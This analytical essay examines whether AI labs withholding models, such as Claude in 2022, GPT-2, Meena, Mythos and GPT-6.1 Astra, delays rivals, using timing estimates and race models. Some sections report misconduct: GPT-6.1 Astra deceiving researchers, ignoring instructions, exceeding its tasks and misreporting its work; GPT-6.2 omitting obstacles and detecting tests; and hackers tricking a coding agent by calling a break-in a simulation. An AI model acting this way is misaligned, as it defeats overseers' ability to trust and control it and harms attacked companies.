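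On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and, as Gan points out, doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. It shows that the labs can agree on safety measures when the government brings them together, not that one lab's example can persuade the rest.

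A rival can also match a safety measure and go faster because of it. In Gan's model, if every lab raises the share of its compute spent on safety research from 5% to 25%, the labs feel safe enough to raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%, but the extra capability research cancels part of the safety benefit. The model doesn't directly cover audits or evaluators, so its result is a warning about incentives rather than a forecast of the accord's effects.

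The evaluators could still affect the pace indirectly if they can see unreleased models and are allowed to tell other labs or the government what they find. A lab would then have more trouble getting ahead in secret, which, by Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, would make a shared slowdown easier to keep.

Rivals would probably change their pace little, if at all, as a deliberate response to a pause as short as Anthropic's. In Gan's baseline, rivals don't respond to a slight slowdown, and the labs' behaviour in 2026 gives no good reason to expect a response in either direction. A rival would also struggle to reorganise its chips and training schedule around a six-week gap. A long pause could have a larger effect, especially if the lab published frightening evidence with it, but no leading lab has tried that.

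## Worked case: the Claude model Anthropic did not release in 2022

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in 2022, decided not to release it, and waited until another company had launched something similar. Amodei still cites the decision as evidence that Anthropic acts on its worries about safety. It is also a good test of the method because we know that OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, whereas for a pause in late 2026 we would have to forecast when a competitor would arrive.

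It is harder to say when Claude would have come out if Anthropic hadn't held it back.

### When Claude was finished

In *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began deploying Claude once the gap between the model and the best publicly available AI had narrowed. It also wrote that it doesn't publish most of its work on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress.

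Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, puts the decision in the summer of 2022. Anthropic, which then had about 50 people, had just finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He worried that releasing it would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so the company held it back and kept testing it. ChatGPT came out "some three months later", which puts the decision around the end of August.

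Both dates could be right. Anthropic may have trained a first version in the spring and spent the summer turning it into the chatbot that impressed its staff. But the two dates give different estimates of the delay. By November, a model ready for the public in June would have been held back twice as long as one ready in late August.

Amodei gave a third figure in early 2025, saying at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that Anthropic had delayed the release by roughly six months. *Introducing Claude* (Willison, 2023) dates the public release to 14 March 2023. Six months before that is mid-September 2022, within about two weeks of Perrigo's date. If Claude had been ready in the spring, the delay would have been more like nine months.

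The release date is also slightly unclear, since Anthropic wrote on 8 March that it had already begun deploying Claude. Some people outside the company had used the model much earlier. Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a 2025 interview that friends and family had access to a version in the messaging app Slack.

### What Anthropic withheld, and who else could have launched

Anthropic finished the model and its researchers worked with it, so the decision not to release it didn't delay the frontier. The company always meant to build the model. It argued that safety research needs large models, because the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only at scale. One of these methods is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. Anthropic withheld public access, which would have shown investors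 and rivals how good a chatbot could be.

Amodei explained the reasoning on a podcast in February 2026, calling the situation "kind of a one-time overhang" (transcript in The Singju Post, *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei*, 2026). Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful their models were, while the public couldn't. The overhang came from unreleased models, not unused chips. If one company launched, the others would have a strong reason to release what they already had.

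OpenAI was the rival most likely to go first. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, reports that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. That month, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for dangerous behaviour. It had also been planning deployment "since early August".

OpenAI kept changing GPT-4 after it "finished training", so the phrase is a little misleading. The system card compares an early version, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, with the launch version, which it had trained further to be helpful and harmless. The early version was more likely to help plan attacks or find sellers of illegal goods. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day as Claude and about seven months after the initial training ended.

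Claude may well have been the most capable model in the spring of 2022, before GPT-4 was finished, but by the end of August GPT-4 was probably more capable. No outsider compared the two at the time, but GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for almost a year after its release.

OpenAI also had weaker models that it could turn into a product much faster. Some employees were building a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface, according to a June 2026 Reuters report carried by Inside Retail. ChatGPT ran on a model from the older GPT-3.5 series. Google also had unreleased chatbots. Anthropic's restraint could delay the public's access to a chatbot only until one of these companies launched its own.

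### Counting the months to ChatGPT

This case applies the rule to public access, with month 0 as the day Anthropic would otherwise have released Claude. Anthropic's own delay, d, runs from month 0 to Claude's release on 14 March 2023. The rival's arrival time, L + s, runs from month 0 to the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Since ChatGPT came first, the delay to public access, D, equals L + s.

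| Date Anthropic could have released Claude | Basis for the date | Anthropic's own delay, d | Delay to public access, D | Replacement rate, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2022 | Trained in the spring and released at once | 286 days | 182 days | 36% |
| 30 August 2022 | Three months before ChatGPT | 196 days | 92 days | 53% |
| 14 September 2022 | Six months before Claude's actual release | 181 days | 77 days | 57% |

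On these dates, the decision could have delayed public access by at most six months, and only if Anthropic had a finished chatbot by the end of spring and would have released it immediately. The later dates, which agree with each other, give two and a half to three months.

Amodei gave an estimate in the same range on the podcast, saying "the world probably gained a few months", and NDTV quotes him in almost the same words. He didn't explain how he got the figure, but the obvious way is to count the time between the decision and ChatGPT's release, as the table does. He also said Anthropic waited until someone else had started the arms race and then felt free to release its own model. By that account, ChatGPT's release ended the delay, even though Claude stayed unavailable for another 104 days.

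ChatGPT may not have been as good as the model Anthropic had withheld. Perrigo calls it a similar product, but Anthropic's statement of 8 March suggests that Claude was still somewhat better than anything the public could use, because it describes the gap as smaller, not as closed. If the 2022 version was already clearly better than ChatGPT, the public had to wait for a model of that quality until 14 March, when Claude and GPT-4 both came out. All of Anthropic's delay would then count, and the replacement rate would be zero.

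This is weak evidence, because Anthropic was describing its own model and had been improving it for months by then. It also matters little for the race Amodei feared, because ChatGPT was good enough to start one.

### Whether rumours of Claude brought ChatGPT forward

OpenAI seems to have launched ChatGPT because of Claude, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the decision did much good. According to the Reuters report in Inside Retail, OpenAI officials had considered launching their chat assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told employees to produce one as quickly as possible. One person recalled the mood as "we got to ship this in two weeks", and ChatGPT came out about two weeks later.

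Reuters attributes this to four unnamed people familiar with the matter, who were recalling events from three and a half years earlier. But the dates are consistent, and an anniversary article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* offers some support. It describes Altman pressing ahead in the hope of beating a competitor to market, while some employees worried that the company was rushing out an unfinished product. The excerpt doesn't name the competitor.

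It is less certain that OpenAI would otherwise have waited until March. It had considered that date "at one point" but may never have planned on it, and with two chatbot projects it might have launched one in December or January anyway. Rumours about a different rival could also have prompted an early launch. Reuters doesn't explain how word of Claude reached OpenAI. Friends and family of Anthropic's staff could have passed it on, as could investors or researchers with contacts at both companies.

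Suppose the report is right and OpenAI would have launched on 14 March 2023 if it had not heard the rumours. The rumours then brought the first popular chatbot forward by 104 days. Had Anthropic kept Claude completely secret, its decision at the end of August would have delayed the arrival of popular chatbots by about six and a half months instead of three.

Critics of Anthropic could also argue that the company sped up the race by building Claude at all. On the same assumptions, they would be right, at least about when the public got a chatbot. If Anthropic had never trained Claude, ChatGPT would have arrived in March. If it had trained Claude and released it in August, the public would have had a chatbot six and a half months earlier. Building Claude but withholding it brought public access forward by three and a half months compared with not building it, although it delayed access by three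 months compared with releasing it. Amodei's "few months" includes only the delay from withholding.

If a rumour was enough to make OpenAI produce ChatGPT in two weeks, an actual launch would surely have prompted a similar response. Suppose Anthropic had released Claude on 30 August and OpenAI had followed two weeks later, making the lag L half a month. ChatGPT actually came three months after that date, so the follower shift s was about +2.5 months. Most of the delay would then have come from OpenAI feeling no urgency without a visible competitor.

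OpenAI might have needed more than two weeks in September, because it had done less work on its chat interface than it had by November. If it had needed two months, L would have been two months and s only one. L and s add up to three months either way, because the date of ChatGPT's launch is fixed.

### Whether a launch by a small company would have started the same rush

Amodei worried more about what competitors would do next than about people using a chatbot. If hardly anyone would have noticed a Claude launch, withholding it can't have delayed the race.

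With about 50 people, Anthropic would have had trouble serving millions of users in 2022. It might have offered Claude only to developers, or kept most people on a waiting list, and neither would have caused much excitement. Claude's actual release in March 2023 is a poor guide to how a 2022 release would have gone. It attracted far less attention than ChatGPT had, but by then the public already had ChatGPT, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day as Claude.

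OpenAI did little to promote ChatGPT either. According to Briefly, the company called it a "low-key research preview" internally and told staff not to present it as a product launch. It then became the fastest-growing consumer application in history. The product seems to have mattered more than the publicity, which makes it more plausible that Claude could have had a similar effect.

The rush also didn't depend on Claude becoming popular. If OpenAI had answered with ChatGPT, that would have set off the rush, and Google and Microsoft would presumably have released their own chatbots, as they did a few months after ChatGPT's actual release. Anthropic's size therefore matters less than it first appears, because OpenAI would have noticed even a launch that drew only specialists' attention.

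How much a later rush delayed more capable models is a separate question. Suppose the money and competition that followed ChatGPT made AI progress k times as fast as before, and that Anthropic's decision postponed this speed-up by m months. During those months, the field made m months of progress at the old pace instead of km. At the faster pace, it takes (k − 1)m/k months to make up the difference, so

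delay to later capabilities = m × (1 − 1/k)

If the decision delayed the rush by three months, and the rush made progress one and a half times as fast, models released some years afterwards arrived one month later than they otherwise would have. If the rush doubled the pace, they arrived six weeks later. Nobody has measured how much the rush sped up progress, and other things were speeding it up at the same time. GPT-4 wasn't affected, because OpenAI had finished training it before the rush began. The decision didn't delay the arrival of the first Claude's capabilities, but it may have slightly delayed Claude's successors and their rivals.

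Holding Claude back may also have delayed regulation. Perrigo points out that ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers Amodei had worried about for years, and by the following July Amodei was testifying before senators. If a chatbot had come out in September instead of November, governments would probably have started paying attention earlier. Delaying a race by a few months is less useful if nobody outside the labs knows it is coming.

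### How close Claude was to a launch

The table assumes that Anthropic could have released Claude as soon as it had finished the model, which is doubtful. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said Anthropic held back because it wasn't sure about the safety properties of such a new technology and wasn't sure it wanted to be the company that started a race. If the safety concerns alone would have held Claude back for months, the worry about a race added little to the delay.

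Two comparisons suggest this could be the case. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training. If Anthropic had taken as long with Claude, starting at the end of August 2022, Claude would have been ready at the end of March 2023, later than its actual release.

Anthropic was also slow to release Claude after ChatGPT started the race on 30 November and removed its reason to wait. The launch took 104 days. If Anthropic needed that long to prepare a product, a decision at the end of August to go ahead would have led to a launch around 12 December, nearly two weeks after ChatGPT. In that case, holding Claude back did not delay public access to this kind of chatbot.

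There are other explanations for the 104 days. Once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic could no longer be first and may have preferred to improve Claude before launching it. If Anthropic had expected to be first, it might have been willing to release something rougher. OpenAI released ChatGPT in about two weeks, although it already had products and a much larger organisation.

Anthropic's losses from the decision are weaker evidence of its sincerity than people often assume, because it couldn't have foreseen most of them in the summer of 2022, when even OpenAI didn't expect much from a chatbot. Amodei says the decision was very expensive and probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo thinks it likely cost the company billions of dollars, and Inside Retail says Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. But Perrigo also says Amodei knew that a release could bring fame and fortune,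 so he must have expected to give up something.

Holding Claude back also gave Amodei more credibility with many people concerned about AI safety, who saw the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money and acclaim. That reputation may have helped the company hire. These benefits don't show that the stated motive was false, and a start-up that cared only about growth would probably have launched. But the motive is relevant to the delay only because it affects when Claude would otherwise have come out.

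Almost all the evidence on that point comes from Anthropic. Its 2023 post is a company statement, and Perrigo relied heavily on interviews at its headquarters. Amodei made his later remarks while answering sceptics. At the Council on Foreign Relations, the interviewer had just raised the suspicion that Anthropic's mission was marketing, and on the podcast Amodei was asking people to judge the company by its actions. Still, he has been fairly modest about the result, telling Perrigo that he suspected it was the right thing to do but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

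### Low, central and high estimates

The estimates below separately cover public access, the start of the rush, and the later capabilities that the rush brought forward. Each compares withholding Claude with releasing it, and assumes that the rush made progress one and a half times as fast.

| Estimate | Main assumption | Delay to public access | Delay to the rush | Delay to later capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
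| Low | Anthropic needed about 15 weeks after August to prepare a launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Central | Anthropic needed a month after August, and OpenAI would have answered two weeks after the launch | 2 months | 1.5 months | 2 weeks |
| High | Claude was ready on 1 June and would have started the rush by itself | 6 months | 6 months | 2 months |

The central estimate is that Anthropic would have launched on 30 September, 61 days before ChatGPT. On that estimate, Anthropic delayed its own launch by 165 days, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT cancelled 63% of that delay. The estimate assumes a month of preparation, which is a guess. A month is more than OpenAI needed in November, since Anthropic was a small company with no product, but much less than Anthropic took that winter.

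Two months is at the low end of what Amodei probably meant by "a few". His figure is reasonable if Claude was nearly ready for the public when he decided to hold it back. The low estimate deserves more weight than the high one, because Amodei's six months and Perrigo's three both imply late summer, and no account describes a product ready to launch in June.

Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing its plans from 2022. The most useful fact would be the date it expected to release Claude before it changed its mind. If it had no such date, records of its safety tests and of the chips it had set aside for customers would show how close it was to releasing Claude. Comparing test results for the summer version of Claude with those for the first version of ChatGPT would settle whether ChatGPT replaced it.

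OpenAI's messages from November 2022 could show whether the company still planned to wait until March and what Altman had heard about Claude. Some of this may still come out in court. A former OpenAI executive has already given a deposition about the board's brief discussion in 2023 of merging OpenAI and Anthropic under Amodei.

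## Other models held back, and how soon they were matched

Most of the evidence about the 2022 Claude comes from Anthropic itself, but outsiders know more about some other models that labs held back. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, Google kept its chatbots Meena and LaMDA from the public until after ChatGPT's release, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that September. Each lab had already built its model, so these decisions delayed public access rather than the frontier. This section therefore counts a model as matched once the public could use something similar from someone else.

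### GPT-2 and the two students

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about 12 times as many as the published one. OpenAI also kept back the training code and data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Amodei co-wrote before he left to found Anthropic, explained that people might use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam.

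OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce and publish GPT-2. It hoped only to keep their number small at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. It released larger versions in May and August 2019, and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) the same day.

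Two master's students at Brown University published their own version first, in late August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that the pair had no experience in language modelling. They adapted the code of a similar model called Grover, rebuilt the training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and trained a model the same size as OpenAI's largest. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 at cloud prices, although Google provided the computing power. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried.

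The students' copy came out about 189 days after OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI would otherwise have published everything in February, it delayed its own release by 264 days, and the copy shortened the public's wait by 28%.

Others could have published sooner. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a model of the largest size. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes a student in Munich, Connor Leahy, who planned to publish his copy and changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Hugging Face and the Grover team also held back their larger models, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a version about as large as those already public. These decisions are better evidence of restraint spreading than anything the labs did in 2026. But a research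 group loses much less by keeping a text generator private than OpenAI or Google would by giving up a flagship product.

OpenAI's restraint also prompted the Brown students to copy the model, which they would have had no reason to do if OpenAI had published it in February. Without their copy, the next public model of that size might have arrived later than August, but probably not much later, because OpenAI noted in November that other developers had since released larger models.

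OpenAI couldn't have predicted any of this. Solaiman and colleagues write that the company didn't know whether or how quickly other labs would publish similar systems, and largely couldn't find out how the replications were going.

### Google's chatbots

Google described a chatbot called Meena in a paper in January 2020. Meena scored 79% on Google's measure of how sensible and specific a chatbot's replies are, and people scored 86%. Google didn't release the model or a public demonstration. It announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, and from August 2022 let people on a waiting list try a few narrow demonstrations of it. Google said it was worried about safety and accuracy, but it also had a very profitable search engine and a reputation to protect, so its motives were probably mixed.

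ChatGPT came out 34 months after the Meena paper and 18 months after Google announced LaMDA. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, 111 days after ChatGPT, on 21 March 2023. At launch, Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA.

In April 2020, three months after the Meena paper, Facebook released BlenderBot, a chatbot that anyone could download. In Facebook's own comparison, 75% of human judges said they would rather have a long conversation with BlenderBot than with Meena. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed, and no chatbot was good enough and easy enough to use to become popular until November 2022. But one as good as Meena was already available in April 2020, so Google's restraint should not be credited with a delay of 34 months.

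Other developers may also have been slow to recognize the value of large language models. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* studied how models like OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, spread to other developers. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build such a model, but they seem not to have realized how useful it would be. If the same was true of chatbots, a popular Google chatbot in 2021 would have brought rivals into the race much sooner, so Google's caution delayed the race by more than the BlenderBot comparison suggests.

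Google's caution also helped to create a competitor. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of the researchers behind its chatbots, left in 2021 after failing to persuade Google to release one. Their start-up, Character.AI, opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT came out.

### Mythos and GPT-5.5

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, including companies whose software many others depend on, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and it completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same.

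Ten attempts are too few to show that the models were equally good. A model that succeeds three times out of ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. But the result suggests that Anthropic was no longer the only lab with a model that could sometimes carry out an attack of this length unaided.

Amodei says Anthropic held Mythos back from February. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with stricter limits, on 9 June. If Anthropic could have launched Mythos in February, it delayed by 101 to 128 days, depending on the day in February, and GPT-5.5 arrived 54 to 81 days into that delay. So OpenAI cancelled 37% to 47% of it. But an early version of Mythos may not have been ready to sell. If Anthropic couldn't have launched before April, withholding Mythos delayed the public release of such a model by at most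 about three weeks, until GPT-5.5 came out.

GPT-5.5 came out so soon after the Mythos announcement that OpenAI must have trained most of it beforehand, so it wasn't a response to Anthropic's restraint or an attempt to copy Mythos. OpenAI would probably have released it at about the same time whatever Anthropic did, which means the follower shift was close to zero.

These dates are also based on what models can do in tests, and customers can't use all of that ability. Labs block many requests for help with hacking, so GPT-5.5 may refuse to break into a network for a customer but do it for a government tester. Anthropic has relied on the same distinction since June. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but organisations have to apply for Mythos, the version without Fable's safeguards.

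So Anthropic was still withholding the dangerous ability in December, long after it had released most of the rest. It is less clear how much this still achieves. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more software flaws than Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, on one of Anthropic's internal tests, but that the two were roughly level on the others. Opus has its own safeguards, so customers may not get its full abilities.

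### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026).

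The problem was awkward for OpenAI because the company had just advertised the opposite. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September launch announcement, described a new test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. An older model without its usual safeguards did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 42 days after the *Journal*'s report, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon the same month. Nobody outside OpenAI has published test results for GPT-6.1, so it's impossible to be certain which of these models matched it. Fable 5.2 is a reasonable guess because it scored seven points above GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's index, which is about six months of progress at the usual rate.

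If Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 were both at least as capable as the shelved model, shelving it delayed OpenAI only briefly. If the model would otherwise have launched on 1 October, OpenAI was delayed by 47 days and the public by 39, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 eight days before OpenAI released GPT-6.2. If it would have launched on 31 October, the delays were 17 and nine days. Customers had GPT-6 Astra throughout, so they were waiting for an upgrade rather than a new kind of product.

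### How the cases compare

| Model | What the lab withheld | Stated reason | First similar model open to the public | Time to match | Basis for calling it a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Largest version, February to November 2019 | Fake news, impersonation, spam | The Brown students' copy | 6 months | Same size, similar accuracy at predicting text |
| Meena | The whole model, from January 2020 | Safety | BlenderBot | 3 months | Judges in Facebook's own test preferred BlenderBot |
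| LaMDA | All but narrow demonstrations, from May 2021 | Safety and accuracy | Character.AI, then ChatGPT | 16 and 18 months | Similar kind of product, no direct test |
| Claude Mythos Preview | General access, February to June 2026 | Skill at hacking | GPT-5.5 | 8 to 12 weeks | Both finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The whole model, from September 2026 | Exceeding its authority, poor reporting of its work | Probably Fable 5.2 | 1 to 6 weeks after the planned launch | Fable's lead over GPT-6 Astra, no test of GPT-6.1 |

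Rivals seem to be matching held-back models faster, but these cases are too few and too varied to establish a trend. BlenderBot took about as long to match Meena as GPT-5.5 took to match Mythos. The length of the gap depends at least as much on how it is measured as on the year. The gap for Meena is three months if measured to BlenderBot but 34 if measured to ChatGPT, and the gap for Mythos is less than a month if measured from its announcement instead of from February.

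GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.2 were almost certainly in development before the leader held back, so they show how far the rival lagged but are little evidence of how rivals respond to restraint. People tend to misread such quick matches as proof that a rival seized its chance. The Brown copy is the only match in the table that the restraint clearly caused.

The table also has a selection problem, because it can include only the withheld models that people heard about. If a lab quietly dropped a dangerous ability and nobody else built it for three years, that successful restraint would be missing. The table would also miss a lab that was about to withhold a model but released it because a competitor launched a better one. The missing cases could therefore make matches look either faster or slower than they usually are.

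Announcing a withheld model may help rivals match it sooner. Rethink Priorities found that, in the cases it studied, publicity about GPT-3's capabilities sped up the development of similar models more than any other factor, including sponsored computing power and open-source tools. OpenAI created the same kind of publicity when it announced GPT-2, as did Anthropic when it announced Mythos. A lab that wants the longest delay should probably say nothing about its model, but then it can't warn anyone or easily recruit outsiders to help prepare.

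### What the labs did with the time

A lab can't count on holding a model back for as long as it plans. In 2022, Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper adds that serious research into a model's effects on society takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

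OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nine months and used the time mainly to study its dangers. It gave four research organisations access to the larger versions. In one Cornell experiment, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI also found that software for detecting GPT-2's text was right about 90% to 95% of the time, but a useful detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. Solaiman and colleagues monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but almost nobody with the skill or a plan to carry it out.

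These results made OpenAI more comfortable about publishing, but they gave the public little new protection, and detection still didn't work well. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the successful copies had made the withholding pointless. That criticism is fair for the last ten weeks, when anyone who wanted such a model could download the students' version. It is too harsh for the six months before the full-size copy appeared, because OpenAI learned in that time that its main fear was premature.

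OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 over specific faults, and it isn't clear that its replacement, GPT-6.2, fixed them. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI had given for scrapping GPT-6.1. The comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 could still be a great improvement on GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, which makes its good results harder to trust.

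The company gained one definite safeguard that autumn. Bloomberg reports that by mid-November it had resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access.

Defenders got more out of the Mythos delay than anyone got from the other four. Mozilla ran an early version of Mythos on the code of its Firefox browser and said that Firefox 150, released on 21 April, fixed 271 security flaws the model had found. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, had led to 22 fixes, though the two searches may not have been equally thorough. Firefox 150 came out two days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so users who had updated were already safer, even if that release ended the practical effect of Anthropic's restraint.

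Defenders can fix more flaws in the first half of a delay than in the second. Suppose that defenders with early access fix 30% of the remaining flaws each month. They will have fixed 51% after two months and 76% after four. If a rival matches the model halfway through a four-month delay, defenders will already have made about two thirds of the fixes that the full delay would have allowed.

This optimistically assumes that fixing starts straight away. Somebody has to check each report, write a repair and get users to install it, and only a few volunteers maintain many of the programs that companies rely on. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, although it had been using the model since February. If most repairs arrive in the third and fourth months, and a rival matches the model after two, most of the benefit of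 holding it back is lost. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so people who are slow to update are in more danger for a while.

Attackers don't need the best model either. In August, hackers told the coding agent Cursor that a break-in was a simulation and used it to attack seven companies, Mediasat reports. A few weeks' head start with Mythos could have protected those companies only if it had uncovered the flaws the hackers used and the companies had installed the fixes before the attack.

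## Whether restraint by the leading lab counts for more than restraint by a trailing one

Suppose everyone knew that the leading lab would reach some capability in month 12, a second lab in month 18 and a trailing lab in month 36. A three-month pause by the leader would delay the frontier by three months. A pause by either of the other labs wouldn't delay it, because the leader would still arrive in month 12. The leader couldn't delay the frontier by more than six months, its lead over the second lab, unless the second lab also slowed down.

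On this timetable, only the leader's restraint matters. But nobody knows the real timetable. A big training run can disappoint, a lab further back can have a better idea, and the lead has passed between companies every few months. A lab that is second today might still be the first to reach a capability that is a year away, so its restraint matters too.

### A race with uncertain dates

The simplest model of this uncertainty gives each lab a constant chance of success every month, regardless of past events and what the other labs do. If the leading lab would take 12 months on average, its rate is 1/12, or roughly an 8% chance in any month. The second lab's rate is 1/18 and the trailing lab's is 1/36. The three rates add up to 1/6, so the first success comes after six months on average, which is sooner than any lab would average alone because only one of them has to succeed.

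If the leader dropped out for good, the other two labs' rates would add up to 1/12, so the first success would take 12 months on average. If the trailing lab dropped out instead, it would take 7.2 months.

For a pause of P months, let S be the sum of all three rates and a the sum without the paused lab. Only the other labs can succeed during the pause, so the race spends (1 − e^(−aP))/a months on average in that stage. With probability e^(−aP), nobody has succeeded when the pause ends, and the three labs together then need another 1/S months on average. Subtracting the 1/S months that the race would have taken anyway gives

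expected frontier delay = (1 − e^(−aP)) × (1/a − 1/S)

| Lab | Average time alone | Chance of being first | Delay from a three-month pause | Delay from a one-year pause | Delay if it leaves for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 12 months | 50% | 1.3 months | 3.8 months | 6 months |
| Second lab | 18 months | 33% | 0.9 months | 2.2 months | 3 months |
| Trailing lab | 36 months | 17% | 0.4 months | 1.0 month | 1.2 months |

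The leader's restraint still counts for most, but a three-month pause by the leader is worth only about three times as much as one by the trailing lab. Under uncertainty, the leader's pause produces 1.3 months of delay, compared with three on the fixed timetable, and the trailing lab's produces 0.4 months, compared with none.

For a very short pause, the expected delay is the length of the pause multiplied by the lab's chance of being first. A one-day pause delays the frontier by a day if the lab would have been first by more than a day, and not at all if a rival would have been first anyway. This approximation holds for any probability distribution of the labs' finishing times, provided the pause doesn't change what rivals do.

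If all three labs paused for three months, the frontier would arrive three months late. The delays from each lab pausing alone would add up to 2.6 months, so pausing together would add another 0.4 months.

Assuming a constant chance is unrealistic, because it implies that a lab is no closer to success after 11 months of work than when it started. It also overstates the chances of labs that are far behind. The trailing lab would take two years longer than the leader on average, yet it beats the leader a quarter of the time.

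The leading American labs are closer together, but their next models are also more predictable. Suppose the second lab is two and a half months behind, and each lab's arrival date has a standard deviation of two months. The second lab then arrives first about 19% of the time, or 4% if the standard deviation is one month. The current order is therefore a fairly good guide to whose restraint would delay the next model, but a poor guide to whose restraint would delay capabilities several years away.

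### Shared ideas and shared chips

The model also assumes that one lab's luck is independent of another's. But labs read the same papers, hire from the same pool of researchers and compete for many of the same chips and electricity supplies. A delay to a new generation of chips can slow them all, and a published idea can help them all.

A trailing lab's pause delays the frontier less when some breakthroughs reach every lab at once. Suppose half of the trailing lab's monthly chance of reaching the capability comes from such breakthroughs, while the average time each lab would take alone stays the same. A three-month pause by the trailing lab then delays the frontier by 0.25 months instead of 0.41. If its whole chance comes from shared breakthroughs, its pause causes no delay, because the other labs would have the capability on the same day. The leader's pause still delays the frontier by about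 1.4 months in both cases.

A pause by the leader can also slow the other labs, since they have less to learn from it. If the other two labs' combined monthly chance fell by a fifth during a three-month pause, the pause would delay the frontier by 1.6 months instead of 1.3. Other labs have less to learn from a trailing lab, so its pause is less likely to slow them.

When chips are scarce, a lab that steps back may even speed up the labs ahead of it if they get its chips, as Anthropic got Colossus 1. Suppose the three labs differ only in compute, and doubling the pace of research takes four times the compute, as Gan assumes. The leader then has nine times the trailing lab's compute, and the second lab has four times. If the trailing lab paused and the other two got its chips, they would have about 8% more compute and work about 4% faster, which would cancel roughly a fifth of the delay from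 the pause.

### What a trailing lab can still change

A trailing lab can push the leader to hurry. In Gan's model, each lab races harder when it has more competitors. With three equal labs, one would delay alone only if a month's delay by all three would cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. With two labs, the threshold is about 0.043 if the prize still makes up half of each lab's expected payoff, so each lab is more willing to delay.

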